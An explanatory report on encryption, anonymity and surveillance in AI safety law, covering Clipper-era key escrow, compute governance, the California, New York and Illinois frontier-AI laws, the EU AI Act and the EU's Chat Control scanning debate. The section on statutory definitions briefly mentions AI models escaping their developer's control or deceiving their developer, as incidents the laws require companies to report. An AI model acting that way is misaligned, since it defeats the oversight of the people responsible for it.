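# Encryption, anonymity and surveillance in AI safety and security law

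## What do encryption, anonymity and computing power have to do with AI safety?

AI safety aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether from misuse or from systems behaving in ways their developers did not intend. Some rules that governments have written or proposed for AI safety or national security affect much more than AI laboratories. They may require a company to verify its customers' identities, monitor what those customers do, track computer chips, get a licence before starting a large project, or shut down a model. Critics say these duties weaken encryption, end anonymous computer use, and shift power to governments and large platforms. Supporters reply that nobody can manage the dangers of AI without them.

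### Encryption, privacy and anonymity

Encryption uses a secret value, called a key, to scramble a message so that only someone with the correct key can read it. How much it protects depends on who holds the key. When a customer checks her bank balance over a café's wireless network, encryption in transit prevents the café's owner from reading the data, but the bank can read all of it. Encryption at rest protects stored data, so a thief who takes a locked laptop cannot read the tax returns on its disk. In end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient hold the keys, so the company carrying their messages cannot read them.

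Police with a court order can get readable records from a bank, but the operator of an end-to-end encrypted service has only scrambled text to give them. A government that wants more from the operator must ask for a backdoor, which is a way into the system built for someone other than its user, or for software that checks messages on the phone before encryption.

Ordinary people have had access to strong encryption for only about fifty years. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) traces the change to 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography. Each user has two linked keys, one public and one private. Anyone can use her public key to scramble a message to her, but only her private key can unscramble it. This meant two strangers could write to each other securely without first meeting to agree on a secret, and the US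 government began to lose its domestic monopoly on electronic ciphers.

Privacy means that nobody else sees the content, and anonymity means that nobody knows who is behind it. A sealed letter with the sender's name on the envelope is private but not anonymous, while an unsigned complaint on a public noticeboard is anonymous but not private. Encryption protects content but does little for anonymity, since a messaging company that cannot read the messages may still hold both people's phone numbers and the time of every message. A law can therefore end anonymity without restricting encryption, for instance by requiring companies to check a customer's passport before renting out a server. Anonymous computing is the use of software, cloud servers or AI systems without giving the provider a verified identity, and it includes much ordinary behaviour, such as downloading a free program.

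People who defend privacy and anonymity are often worried about a future government rather than the present one. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, quote Philip Zimmermann, who released the free encryption program PGP in 1991. He told the US Senate in 1996 that democracies sometimes elect very bad people, and that the wrong technical infrastructure would let such a government watch every move its opponents made.

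### The Clipper chip and the export controls

Zimmermann was speaking during a dispute that began on 16 April 1993, when the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones. The chip depended on key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the user's key. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) described a voluntary programme that would give Americans stronger encryption than many commercial products offered, while still letting officials with legal authority for a wiretap listen to criminals. Each chip had its own key, and two federal bodies, the standards institute NIST and the Treasury Department, were each to hold half of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the chip's serial number, the key for that call (encrypted with the chip's own key) and a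 16-bit checksum, a short number the receiving chip used to check that the block was genuine. An agent with a wiretap order would intercept the call, decrypt the block with a key common to all the chips and read the serial number. The two agencies would then supply their halves of the chip's key, and the agent could join them to decrypt the key for the call.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that a user could keep the strong cipher while preventing wiretapping. The receiving chip did not know the sender's own key, so it could check only a 16-bit checksum, which about one random block in 65,536 will pass. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) reported that his equipment tested a block in 38 milliseconds and would need about 42 minutes on average to find a forgery, which is too slow for a telephone call but tolerable for email or stored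 files. The flaw let users block the government's access to their messages without exposing anyone's messages. NIST (1994) answered that the technology still met its basic design objective. Kehl and colleagues call the discovery the final death blow, but in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) Blaze thinks that key escrow would have failed anyway: a growing database of keys was an attractive target, and Clipper required special hardware at a time when software could encrypt for almost nothing. The public did not want it either, and only two of the 320 comments that NIST received were favourable. In 1996 the administration tried a version in which private companies would hold the keys. Jarvis and Martin, who interviewed former officials, industry figures and activists in 2021, conclude that the policy failed because the technology industry feared losing foreign customers, although a former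 technical director at the National Security Agency (NSA), which designed Clipper's cipher, told them that the court rulings of the time were the main cause.

The government's leverage came from export controls, laws that require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology to certain countries or people. Until 1996 the United States listed encryption as a munition, and many manufacturers sold the weak, exportable version of a product at home as well to avoid making two versions. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, sued in 1995, and a federal court held that source code is speech under the First Amendment and that the licensing rules restrained it unlawfully. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in May 1999, but the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that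 it then withdrew the opinion for a rehearing, which never took place because the government changed the rules. In September 1999 the White House lifted virtually all restrictions on exports of retail encryption. The restrictions had been only partly effective for years because encryption was also available from foreign suppliers. In 1993 a trade association had counted 143 foreign encryption products on the market and 133 American ones.

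### Why chips are easier to count than software

Anyone can copy a program, and no government can recall code that has already crossed the border. But AI systems also depend on compute, which is harder to copy. Compute is the processing power used to train and run them, and it comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres.

Training a large model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, an enormous set of numbers, using vast amounts of text, images or other data. Engineers measure this work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would take about 3,200 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, while 20,000 such chips sharing the work at full speed would take about 58 days. Real clusters run below full speed, so they need more chips or more time. They also need fast connections between the chips, cooling,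 and a great deal of electricity.

Data centres large enough to train advanced AI models are hard to hide. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the size class used to train GPT-4, with a power capacity above 100 megawatts, existed in 2023. It adds that a chip's owner can stop others from using it, which nobody can do with a published algorithm, and that inspectors can count chips and look up their performance. A few companies also dominate the supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML built, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. Those shares date from 2023 or earlier, and the argument is weaker if competitors have gained market share since.

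It also applies much better to training a model than to running one. A copy of a trained model runs on a small fraction of the hardware used to train it, and Sastry and colleagues concede that small, specialised models may be dangerous while needing little compute. Better algorithms also let a developer reach a given level of ability with fewer chips.

### The safety case

The argument for regulating AI through computing power begins with misuse. A capable model may help someone attack computer networks or design a pathogen, and the harm can spread far beyond the place where the model runs. A government cannot respond to misuse that it cannot detect. Supporters propose starting with chips because they are among the few things in the supply chain that a government can track.

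The law usually regulates harmful products when someone sells or uses them. Sastry and colleagues expect rules on the use of AI too, but think they will not be enough. Once a model's parameters have been published or stolen, copies can run on machines that no regulator knows about, in the hands of people who do not fear a fine. A design for a pathogen needs to leave the system only once to be dangerous. Some risks might also arise inside an AI laboratory, before a model is released. Sastry and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a comparison, since it covers the precursors of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

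I find no weak step in this reasoning as it applies to very large training runs, which few organisations can afford and which leave a physical trace.

It applies much less to ordinary people who ask a finished model questions or rent a few chips, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. They want governments to leave small-scale computing alone, use compute controls only where a risk justifies acting in advance, and attach procedural safeguards. They warn that such controls could threaten personal privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power. Their paper makes an argument but does not measure results, and some of the mechanisms it discusses still need fundamental research. Three of its eight lead authors listed OpenAI, a company such rules would cover, as an affiliation.

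### Five things a rule can demand

A rule can require a company to identify its users, monitor them, locate chips, obtain a licence, or switch a model off. Each requirement gives someone new information or control, and often a company gets it before the state does.

Identification rules usually follow the model of banking. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a firm to verify and record a customer's identity before serving them. The firm then holds a file of names and documents that the state can ask for, and much depends on whether the state needs a court order or receives the file routinely. Like Clipper's database of keys, the file also attracts thieves.

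Monitoring concerns what people do. Here too, the company collects the record, and the state learns what the law requires the company to report. The amount of information varies widely. A cloud provider that reports the total FLOP of a customer's training run gives the regulator a single number, whereas a chatbot company that reviews conversations may learn about a user's health, politics or marriage. AI rules that require content monitoring also conflict with encryption, because a company cannot inspect encrypted content unless it can decrypt it.

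A duty to locate applies to hardware. Location verification is a technical check that an AI chip is where its buyer says it is. Sastry and colleagues also discuss an international chip registry. Location verification gives the state a way to enforce its export controls. If the signal passes through the manufacturer, the manufacturer also learns where customers keep machines they have bought outright.

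Under licensing, a company needs an official's approval before it can act. The state gains both control and information, because the application has to describe the project. Companies gain no power over their users, but a large firm can bear the legal costs more easily than a small rival and so may face less competition.

Switching off a model is a matter of control alone. A company that runs a model on its own servers can already close an account or withdraw the model, and a law can let the state order it to do so. Enforcement built into the chips would go further, because it could let an outside authority disable hardware in someone else's building. Sastry and colleagues also discuss multiparty control, under which a risky training run could go ahead only if several parties consented, so that no single government or company would control the decision. The developer of an open-weight model,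 whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware, cannot switch off the copies already in circulation.

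## Do the main AI safety laws require anyone to be identified or monitored?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most powerful AI models, and the European Union regulates such models through its AI Act. None of the four laws requires a company to check who its users are or to read what they type. They require AI developers to write safety plans, report serious incidents and, in New York and Illinois, disclose their owners to the state. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have made data-centre operators identify their largest customers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

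### Who the laws cover

The three state laws share their main thresholds. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the California statute, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose gross revenues, including those of their affiliates, were above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A university group that rents 100 chips for a month, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would use less than 0.3 per cent of the threshold number of operations.

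The laws address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

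The definition of a "critical safety incident" matters for privacy because it limits what companies have to report. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, theft of model parameters or loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. If someone asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent and it refuses, none of the three state laws requires the company to tell anyone.

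### What companies have to tell the government

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Orzechowski, Touma and colleagues, 2026). A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and a report with each new model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from its internal use of its models. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to that office, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

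An incident report to the office under SB 53 gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use. The law does not require a user's name, but it does not forbid a company from including one. A company that blacks out part of a published document must keep the full version for five years, but the law does not expressly give officials a right to demand it. Large developers must also let safety staff report dangers internally without giving their names.

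New York's RAISE Act is very similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' required frameworks as identical. They nearly are, but New York requires developers to describe their practices "in detail". Developers must report incidents within 72 hours.

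New York requires large AI developers to identify themselves. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement naming itself, its offices and three contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it or did so in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50 per cent. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services receives these statements and may add reporting duties by regulation. The act's examples of such duties concern developers' plans and information about incidents, but the power is broad and has no express exception for data about users.

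Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring an independent audit every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. In the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the enacted text, audits begin in 2028 and the auditor can see unredacted documents. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General get a redacted audit report. Illinois also has New York's ownership disclosures and 72-hour deadline.

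The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. It has no revenue test. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The provider must also keep technical documentation. The Commission can demand this documentation through its AI Office and can require access to the model to evaluate it. The Act also has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, which require automatic logs of how a system operates.

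The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers of general-purpose models to show that they are meeting their duties. It comes closer to monitoring users than the state laws do. Its examples of safety measures include filtering a model's inputs and outputs and limiting access to vetted users, and it mentions privacy-preserving logs as one way to watch for problems after release. Signatories can control the risks by other means instead. The Code also calls on them to encrypt the parameters of unreleased models.

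| Law | Whose identity must the company check or disclose? | What must it record? | Who can demand the records? | Does any clause restrict encryption? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Nobody's | Safety framework, model reports, risk summaries and incidents; unredacted documents for five years | The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and risk summaries; no duty to hand over user records | No |
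| New York RAISE Act | Its own, its major owners' and its contacts'; no duty to identify users | Much the same as California, plus the ownership statement | The new state office receives reports and can add reporting duties; no express duty to hand over user records | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (engrossed text) | Its own, its major owners' and its contacts'; no duty to identify users | Much the same as New York, plus the audit report, kept for as long as a model is deployed and five years more | The auditor sees unredacted material; the state agency and Attorney General can request the redacted audit report | No |
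| EU AI Act, general-purpose models, with the Code | No duty to identify users; the Code offers vetted access as an option | Technical documentation, test results and serious incidents | The European Commission, through the AI Office; national authorities may also receive incident reports | No; the Code asks for encryption of unreleased parameters |

### How voluntary monitoring can become binding

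The state laws could still lead to monitoring indirectly, because they require a large developer to comply with its own framework. If a company promises in its framework to screen conversations for requests about pathogens, the Attorney General can sue it for failing to do so, even though the legislature never required screening. The penalty can reach $1 million in California, and $3 million for repeated violations in New York and Illinois. The company may drop the promise, but it has to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

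The Illinois audit could widen access to those conversations. An auditor checking whether the screening works might ask for samples, since the engrossed text entitles the auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job. The developer may restrict copying and insist that the auditor read documents on its premises to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, but the text does not list users' privacy as a reason for these precautions.

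### SB 1047 and the customers of large data centres

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) was also mainly about developers, but its section 22604 would have regulated companies that operate a "computing cluster". The bill defined this as a set of machines that can train AI, are connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, and can in theory perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster at that threshold has the capacity of 100,000 of the chips in the university example and, at full speed, could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days.

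The duties applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model". Until 2027, this meant a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, or one made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million. The operator would have needed written procedures to do the following:

1. Collect the customer's identity, business purpose, email address, telephone number and payment details, including any credit card number or cryptocurrency wallet address.
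2. Assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model.
3. Validate the information and repeat the assessment before each further use, if the customer repeatedly used that much computing power.
4. Keep the internet addresses from which the customer reached or administered the machines, with the date and time of each access.
5. Keep appropriate records of these steps for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request.
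6. Be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

An operator that broke these rules faced a penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a $10 million limit for related violations. The bill did not require the Attorney General to get a court order before asking for the records.

The bill also did not require operators to read customers' data or weaken their encryption. An operator could have asked what the customer was planning and written down the answer. This protected privacy but made the rule easier to evade, because the bill gave operators no way to check whether the answer was true.

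The bill was also unclear about when this duty applied. It set no period for adding up a customer's computing power, and it required operators to question "prospective" customers about a total they might reach only later. A cautious operator might have collected details from many customers who never came close to training a covered model.

### The objections and the defence

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected to an early version of the bill in March 2024 (EFF, 2024). It was worried about the personal information operators would collect and the records they would keep for seven years, and said the bill did not make clear how officials could demand the information or a shutdown. That version gave a proposed Frontier Model Division and the Attorney General access to the records. The final bill kept only the Attorney General's access.

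An industry coalition made similar complaints that August in a letter published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024). The coalition argued that operators would have to collect personal data and predict their customers' intentions, and that these duties and the developers' "kill switch" violated customers' privacy and security. It quoted a version of the bill that required operators to assess whether a customer meant to "deploy" a covered model. The final text required them to assess only whether the customer meant to train one, so they did not have to predict how customers would release their models.

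Supporters of SB 1047 thought it was modest. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed the bill's co-sponsors as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, called it the best "light-touch bill" anyone was going to get, and stressed that its main duties applied only to people who trained or fine-tuned extremely expensive models or rented out a very large computing cluster. The final bill let cluster operators accept a company's contact details in place of an individual's.

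This is a good answer to the fear that ordinary people would lose their anonymity. A customer who spends $100 million on computing has almost certainly signed a contract and supplied payment details already, so the operator would have learned little new. But it does not answer EFF's complaint about state access, because the Attorney General would have gained a standing right to request records about a private company's customers, and the bill put few limits on how that right could be used.

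In his veto message, Newsom criticised the bill for focusing on the largest and most expensive models. He did not mention the cluster section, so the veto is not evidence that the privacy objections succeeded. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, he then convened a working group, and SB 53 was meant to implement its recommendations. The committee described the new bill as "much narrower than its predecessor".

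SB 53 kept none of section 22604, so it has no customer checks, access logs or shutdown duty for data-centre operators. It did keep SB 1047's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and calls for a process to decide which users and projects the cluster would support. That process would affect people who apply to use the cluster, and it depends on state funding. New York and Illinois later adopted SB 1047's 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and Illinois adopted annual audits, but neither state revived the customer identification rules.

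### Is AI safety law surveillance law?

The four current laws do not require surveillance, if that means watching the people who use AI or rent computers. They mostly give governments information about developers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as an arrangement in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. SB 1047 included customer surveillance, but its successor, SB 53, regulates frontier developers without it. Other measures, such as the proposed federal rules on identifying cloud customers, need to be judged separately.

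The laws could also change as officials put them into practice. Ziosi and colleagues want California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. If someone used a model to cause one, investigators would want to see that person's conversations with it, and a future reporting rule would have to specify whether they need a warrant.

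## Do scanning laws and access orders weaken encrypted messaging?

Some scanning laws and access orders weaken encrypted messaging. A company that scans unencrypted messages on its own servers is monitoring its users, but it doesn't weaken encryption, because it could already read those messages. Scanning messages on a user's phone before they are encrypted, or building in access for the police, removes the protection that end-to-end encryption is meant to provide. The European Union has debated scanning on both servers and phones since 2022, and in 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups.

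Scanning laws and access orders are policing and child-protection measures rather than AI safety laws, but they involve AI. Companies use classifiers, which are AI programs trained to sort content into categories. These look for child abuse images that nobody has catalogued and for grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them. People also use AI to make abuse material, and campaigners cite this as a reason for new powers. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and gets it taken down, counted 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

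### How the software finds abuse material

The older method looks for copies of images that investigators already know. Companies have used the best-known program, PhotoDNA, since 2009, according to WAVE's *Notes to Editors*, which name the computer scientist Hany Farid as its key developer. The program reduces a picture to a small greyscale version, divides it into a grid and measures how the brightness changes in each cell, which gives a list of numbers called a perceptual hash. The company compares this hash with those of confirmed abuse images and treats the picture as a match if its hash is close enough to one of them. Unlike an ordinary cryptographic hash, which changes completely if a single pixel is altered, a perceptual hash hardly changes when someone resizes a picture or saves it at lower quality.

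This tolerance also allows errors and tricks. In its 2022 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated PhotoDNA's false-match rate at no more than one in 50 billion, but that estimate excludes pictures deliberately designed to match. In an open letter of 1 December 2026, 594 security and privacy researchers called this kind of matching "considerably less precise and secure than originally claimed", according to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal*. F-News' *EU-Chatkontrolle* reports that they also said the systems are easy to evade and a targeted attack could falsely incriminate hundreds of thousands of people. The IWF's chief technology officer, Dan Sexton, has dismissed such objections as misconceptions about how detection works.

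Hash matching cannot find new photographs or newly generated AI images, because no database holds their hashes. To detect these, a company needs a classifier, which estimates the likelihood that an image shows abuse or that a conversation is grooming. The operator chooses the score at which the software flags content. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also flags more innocent people, since the same picture can be a crime or a medical record depending on who took it and why. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Google's software had flagged a San Francisco father who photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account.

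### Why scanning on the phone defeats encryption

The server of an end-to-end encrypted service carries only scrambled data, so PhotoDNA and classifiers can't usefully scan messages there. Client-side scanning moves the check to the phone, where software inspects a photograph or message before encryption or after decryption and can send a report if it finds a match. This leaves the keys in place and the cipher as strong as before, but it means someone other than the two correspondents can learn what a message contains, which end-to-end encryption is meant to prevent.

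In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would compare photographs with a list of known abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, and that its staff would review them only after about 30 matches. Within two weeks, outside researchers had extracted the hashing program from Apple's software and produced two different pictures with the same hash. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022.

Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and colleagues, including Whitfield Diffie, co-inventor of public-key cryptography, and Matt Blaze, who found the flaw in the Clipper chip, wrote *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021) in response to plans of this kind. They argued that client-side scanning is riskier in one respect than scanning on a server, because the software has access to material on the device that its owner may never have sent to anyone. Users cannot inspect the list of forbidden images, since publishing it would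 be illegal and would help offenders, so they cannot tell whether a government has added political material. Changing what the software looks for takes only an update to the list. Criminals can also take the software apart on their own phones and test images until one gets through.

In *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022), Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical officials at Britain's signals intelligence agency, saw no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many situations, provided that engineers designed it for a specific harm. As a safeguard, Apple's plan would have used only hashes that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied independently. This would have made it harder for one government to add a picture of a protest to the list. But the safeguard depends on the law staying the same, because a legislature that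 can compel a company to scan can also compel it to use a different list. It also wouldn't work for classifiers, which have no list for two organisations to compare.

A narrow scan for known images would reveal little about most people, while a classifier would reveal much more. Either would end the guarantee that the provider cannot learn what is in a message.

### What happens when a classifier checks a billion messages

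Abusive messages are so rare that most of the messages even a good classifier flags are innocent. Suppose, for illustration, that people send 1 billion messages a day, of which 1,000 are abusive. A classifier that finds 90 per cent of the abusive messages and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest would flag 900 abusive messages and about 1 million innocent ones each day.

- It correctly flags 900 messages (90 per cent of 1,000).
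- It wrongly flags about 1 million (0.1 per cent of 999,999,000).
- Only about one alarm in 1,100 is correct.

If each alarm took 30 seconds to review, the company would need more than 1,000 reviewers working eight-hour days, and they would spend nearly all their time looking at innocent people's messages. For half the alarms to be correct, the classifier could flag only about one in 1.1 million innocent messages.

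A much larger share of alarms is correct when police scan only the messages of people they already have grounds to suspect. If 1 in 100 of 1 million such messages is abusive, the same classifier finds 9,000 of the 10,000 abusive messages and wrongly flags 990 others, so about nine in ten alarms are correct. This statistical argument for limiting scans to suspects does not depend on one's view of privacy.

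A classifier's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, depends on how much abuse the data contains. Vendors' test figures can therefore obscure how many false alarms it would raise on real messages. The Commission's impact assessment cited a classifier from Thorn, an American non-profit that develops detection software, which found 80 per cent of the abuse images in the test data with a precision of 99.9 per cent. If half of the test images showed abuse, the classifier wrongly flagged about 0.08 per cent of the innocent ones. At those rates, the billion messages in the example would produce 800 correct alarms and about 800,000 false ones.

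Critics report much higher error rates. CEPIS, a federation of European computing societies, says that classifiers for images and text have error rates of up to 20 per cent. In their letter, the researchers say more cautiously that nobody can currently build a reliable system for detecting new images or grooming with error rates below a few per cent. Neither figure can be used directly in the calculation, because an "error rate" may combine missed abuse with false alarms, and a company that checks only images would examine far fewer than a billion items. But even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would be ten times the rate in the example.

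American companies send their reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US clearing house that passes them to police abroad. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received about 205,700 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and found that about 48 per cent did not concern a crime under German law. Some were false alarms, while others involved material that is legal in Germany but not in the United States, so the figure does not measure the software's accuracy. It does show that tens of thousands of people came to the attention of the police in one year over something that was not a crime in Germany. Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* reports that EU rules require a person to check a suspected case before the company forwards it. This reduces the number of false reports, but it requires a stranger to look at private pictures.

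### The case for scanning

Child-protection groups begin their case for scanning with the volume of abuse material. NCMEC received 20.5 million reports of suspected child sexual exploitation in 2024, covering about 29 million separate incidents. The IWF confirmed abuse material in more than 312,000 reports in 2025, which its *Joint Statement Calling for a Durable Legal Framework to Protect Children* (2026) called the worst year on record. A child is harmed again each time an image of their abuse circulates, and software can remove known copies far faster than people can. Some reports also lead police to a child who is currently being abused. In Eurochild's *This is sadly no April Fool’s joke* (2026), 247 organisations called detection at scale "indispensable and foundational".

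In December 2020 a change in EU privacy law left companies without a clear legal basis for scanning, and Facebook stopped scanning in Europe. Over the next 18 weeks, NCMEC recorded 58 per cent fewer reports concerning the EU. This is convincing evidence that scanning produces reports, but it is much harder to say how many of the missing reports would have led to a conviction or a rescue. CEPIS interprets the Commission's own 2025 report as finding no demonstrated link between mass scanning and prosecutions or rescues. After years of scanning, that is a serious gap in the evidence, although it may reflect poor record-keeping by companies and police as much as poor results.

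Supporters of scanning also oppose limiting it to suspects. Hannah Swirsky, the IWF's head of policy, told TechRadar's *Chat Control* that this would be a mistake given the scale of the problem. Police often have no suspect until a company reports an image. If companies could scan only after suspicion arose, police would lose those first leads unless they came from victims, other users, undercover officers or searches of public websites.

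### Chat Control from 2022 to July 2026

The Commission proposed a permanent law, the Child Sexual Abuse Regulation, which its critics call Chat Control, on 11 May 2022. A provider would first assess the risk of offenders using its service, then reduce that risk, for instance through age checks. If the risk remained too high, a national authority could ask a court or an independent administrative body for a detection order. Mondaq's *Chat Control* explains that an order could last up to 24 months for abuse material and 12 months for grooming, and could cover end-to-end encrypted services. The provider of such a service could comply only by scanning on users' devices or by giving up the encryption.

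The European Parliament rejected this in November 2023 and excluded end-to-end encrypted communications from detection orders. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, took longer. Its six-month rotating presidency tried limiting the duty to high-risk services, then asking users to consent to scanning on their phones. A July 2025 draft covered only images and web links, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*. None of these versions won enough support. On 30 October 2025 the Danish presidency gave up on compulsory detection, and on 26 November the governments agreed to make voluntary scanning permanent.

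Since 2021, an interim regulation had allowed voluntary scanning by temporarily exempting it from the EU's rules on the confidentiality of communications. The exemption was due to end on 3 April 2026. In March the Parliament refused to extend it without restrictions, and it lapsed. Mondaq reports that the extension failed by 307 votes to 306. But Patrick Breyer, a former member of the Parliament who campaigns against scanning, wrote that the one-vote majority had rejected the automated assessment of unknown material. Tsai (2025) later added Breyer's passage to *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*.

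The lapse was not a clean test of what happens when companies stop scanning, because accounts differ on whether they all stopped. The Council said that companies' detection work had stopped, but Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, wrote in June that some large technology companies were still scanning without a legal basis.

In June the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, told national leaders that it was time to move forward on interim rules. The Council adopted a position on 2 July, and the Parliament took it up at second reading, where the EU treaties require a majority of all members, 361 out of 720, to reject or amend the Council's text. Otherwise the text becomes law. This rule probably explains why accounts of July's events conflict. Mondaq describes a vote on 9 July, with 311 against, 228 in favour and 92 abstentions, as a second rejection,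 but 311 votes would have been 50 short of the majority needed to reject the text. F-News writes that the Parliament approved the exemption without a majority.

The Parliament made one important change to the text, which the Council accepted when it gave final approval on 23 July. The exemption, which now runs until 3 April 2028, does not cover messaging services where end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied", in the words of The Brussels Times' *EU approves temporary law for online platforms to resume child abuse detection*. The phrase "will be" matters because client-side scanning software examines a photograph on a phone before it is encrypted, so a clause that protected only encrypted messages would have left a loophole. Bluewin notes that the old exemption allowed client-side scanning and that the new one rules it out.

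### The talks on a permanent law

According to Meister, negotiators provisionally agreed in June 2026 to leave encrypted content out of the permanent law as well. They still disagreed about scanning unencrypted content. The Parliament wants to require companies to scan suspects' communications, but only for known material and with a judge's approval. The governments want companies to be free to scan all their users. Their own legal service considers this unlawful because it still amounts to a general search of private communications. The governments doubt that the Parliament's orders would be practical, and point out that police can already demand a suspect's data from a provider and search it themselves.

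A sixth round of talks ended without agreement on 29 September. In November a leaked German diplomatic report described an idea to involve the leaders of the Parliament's political groups, bypassing its negotiators. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the Irish presidency denied having contacted them. A leaked presidency paper of 27 November would make the voluntary exemption permanent and add detection orders for individual users or parts of a service, heise online's *Chat scanning* reported. The orders would cover known and new material, and negotiators would consider grooming later. Konstantin Macher of the campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft said this was no compromise, because it gives the Parliament the targeted orders it asked for but keeps the mass scanning they were meant to replace.

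According to Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, the German Bar Association says that the new text no longer explicitly protects end-to-end encrypted messages in the part on voluntary scanning, and that this could permit client-side scanning. The change would not require anyone to scan, but the history of the interim rules supports the association's reading. Under those rules, which had no clause forbidding it, companies could lawfully scan on devices until April 2026.

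| Text | Who could be scanned? | Is scanning compulsory? | End-to-end encrypted messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim rules, 2021 to April 2026 | All users of a service | No | Client-side scanning allowed |
| Commission proposal, 2022 | Users of a service under a detection order | Yes, under an order | Included |
| Interim rules, July 2026 to April 2028 | All users of a service | No | Excluded |
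| Parliament's position in the talks | Suspects, with a judge's approval | Yes, under an order | Excluded |
| Irish presidency paper, November 2026 | All users voluntarily; single users or parts of a service under an order | Both kinds | Explicit protection dropped for voluntary scanning, according to the German Bar Association |

The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss the text. Reuter wrote that afternoon that it was far from certain that negotiators would finish on 8 December as planned. O'Keeffe (2026) reported the same day, in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*, that the IWF was pressing Ireland to conclude the law "without delay".

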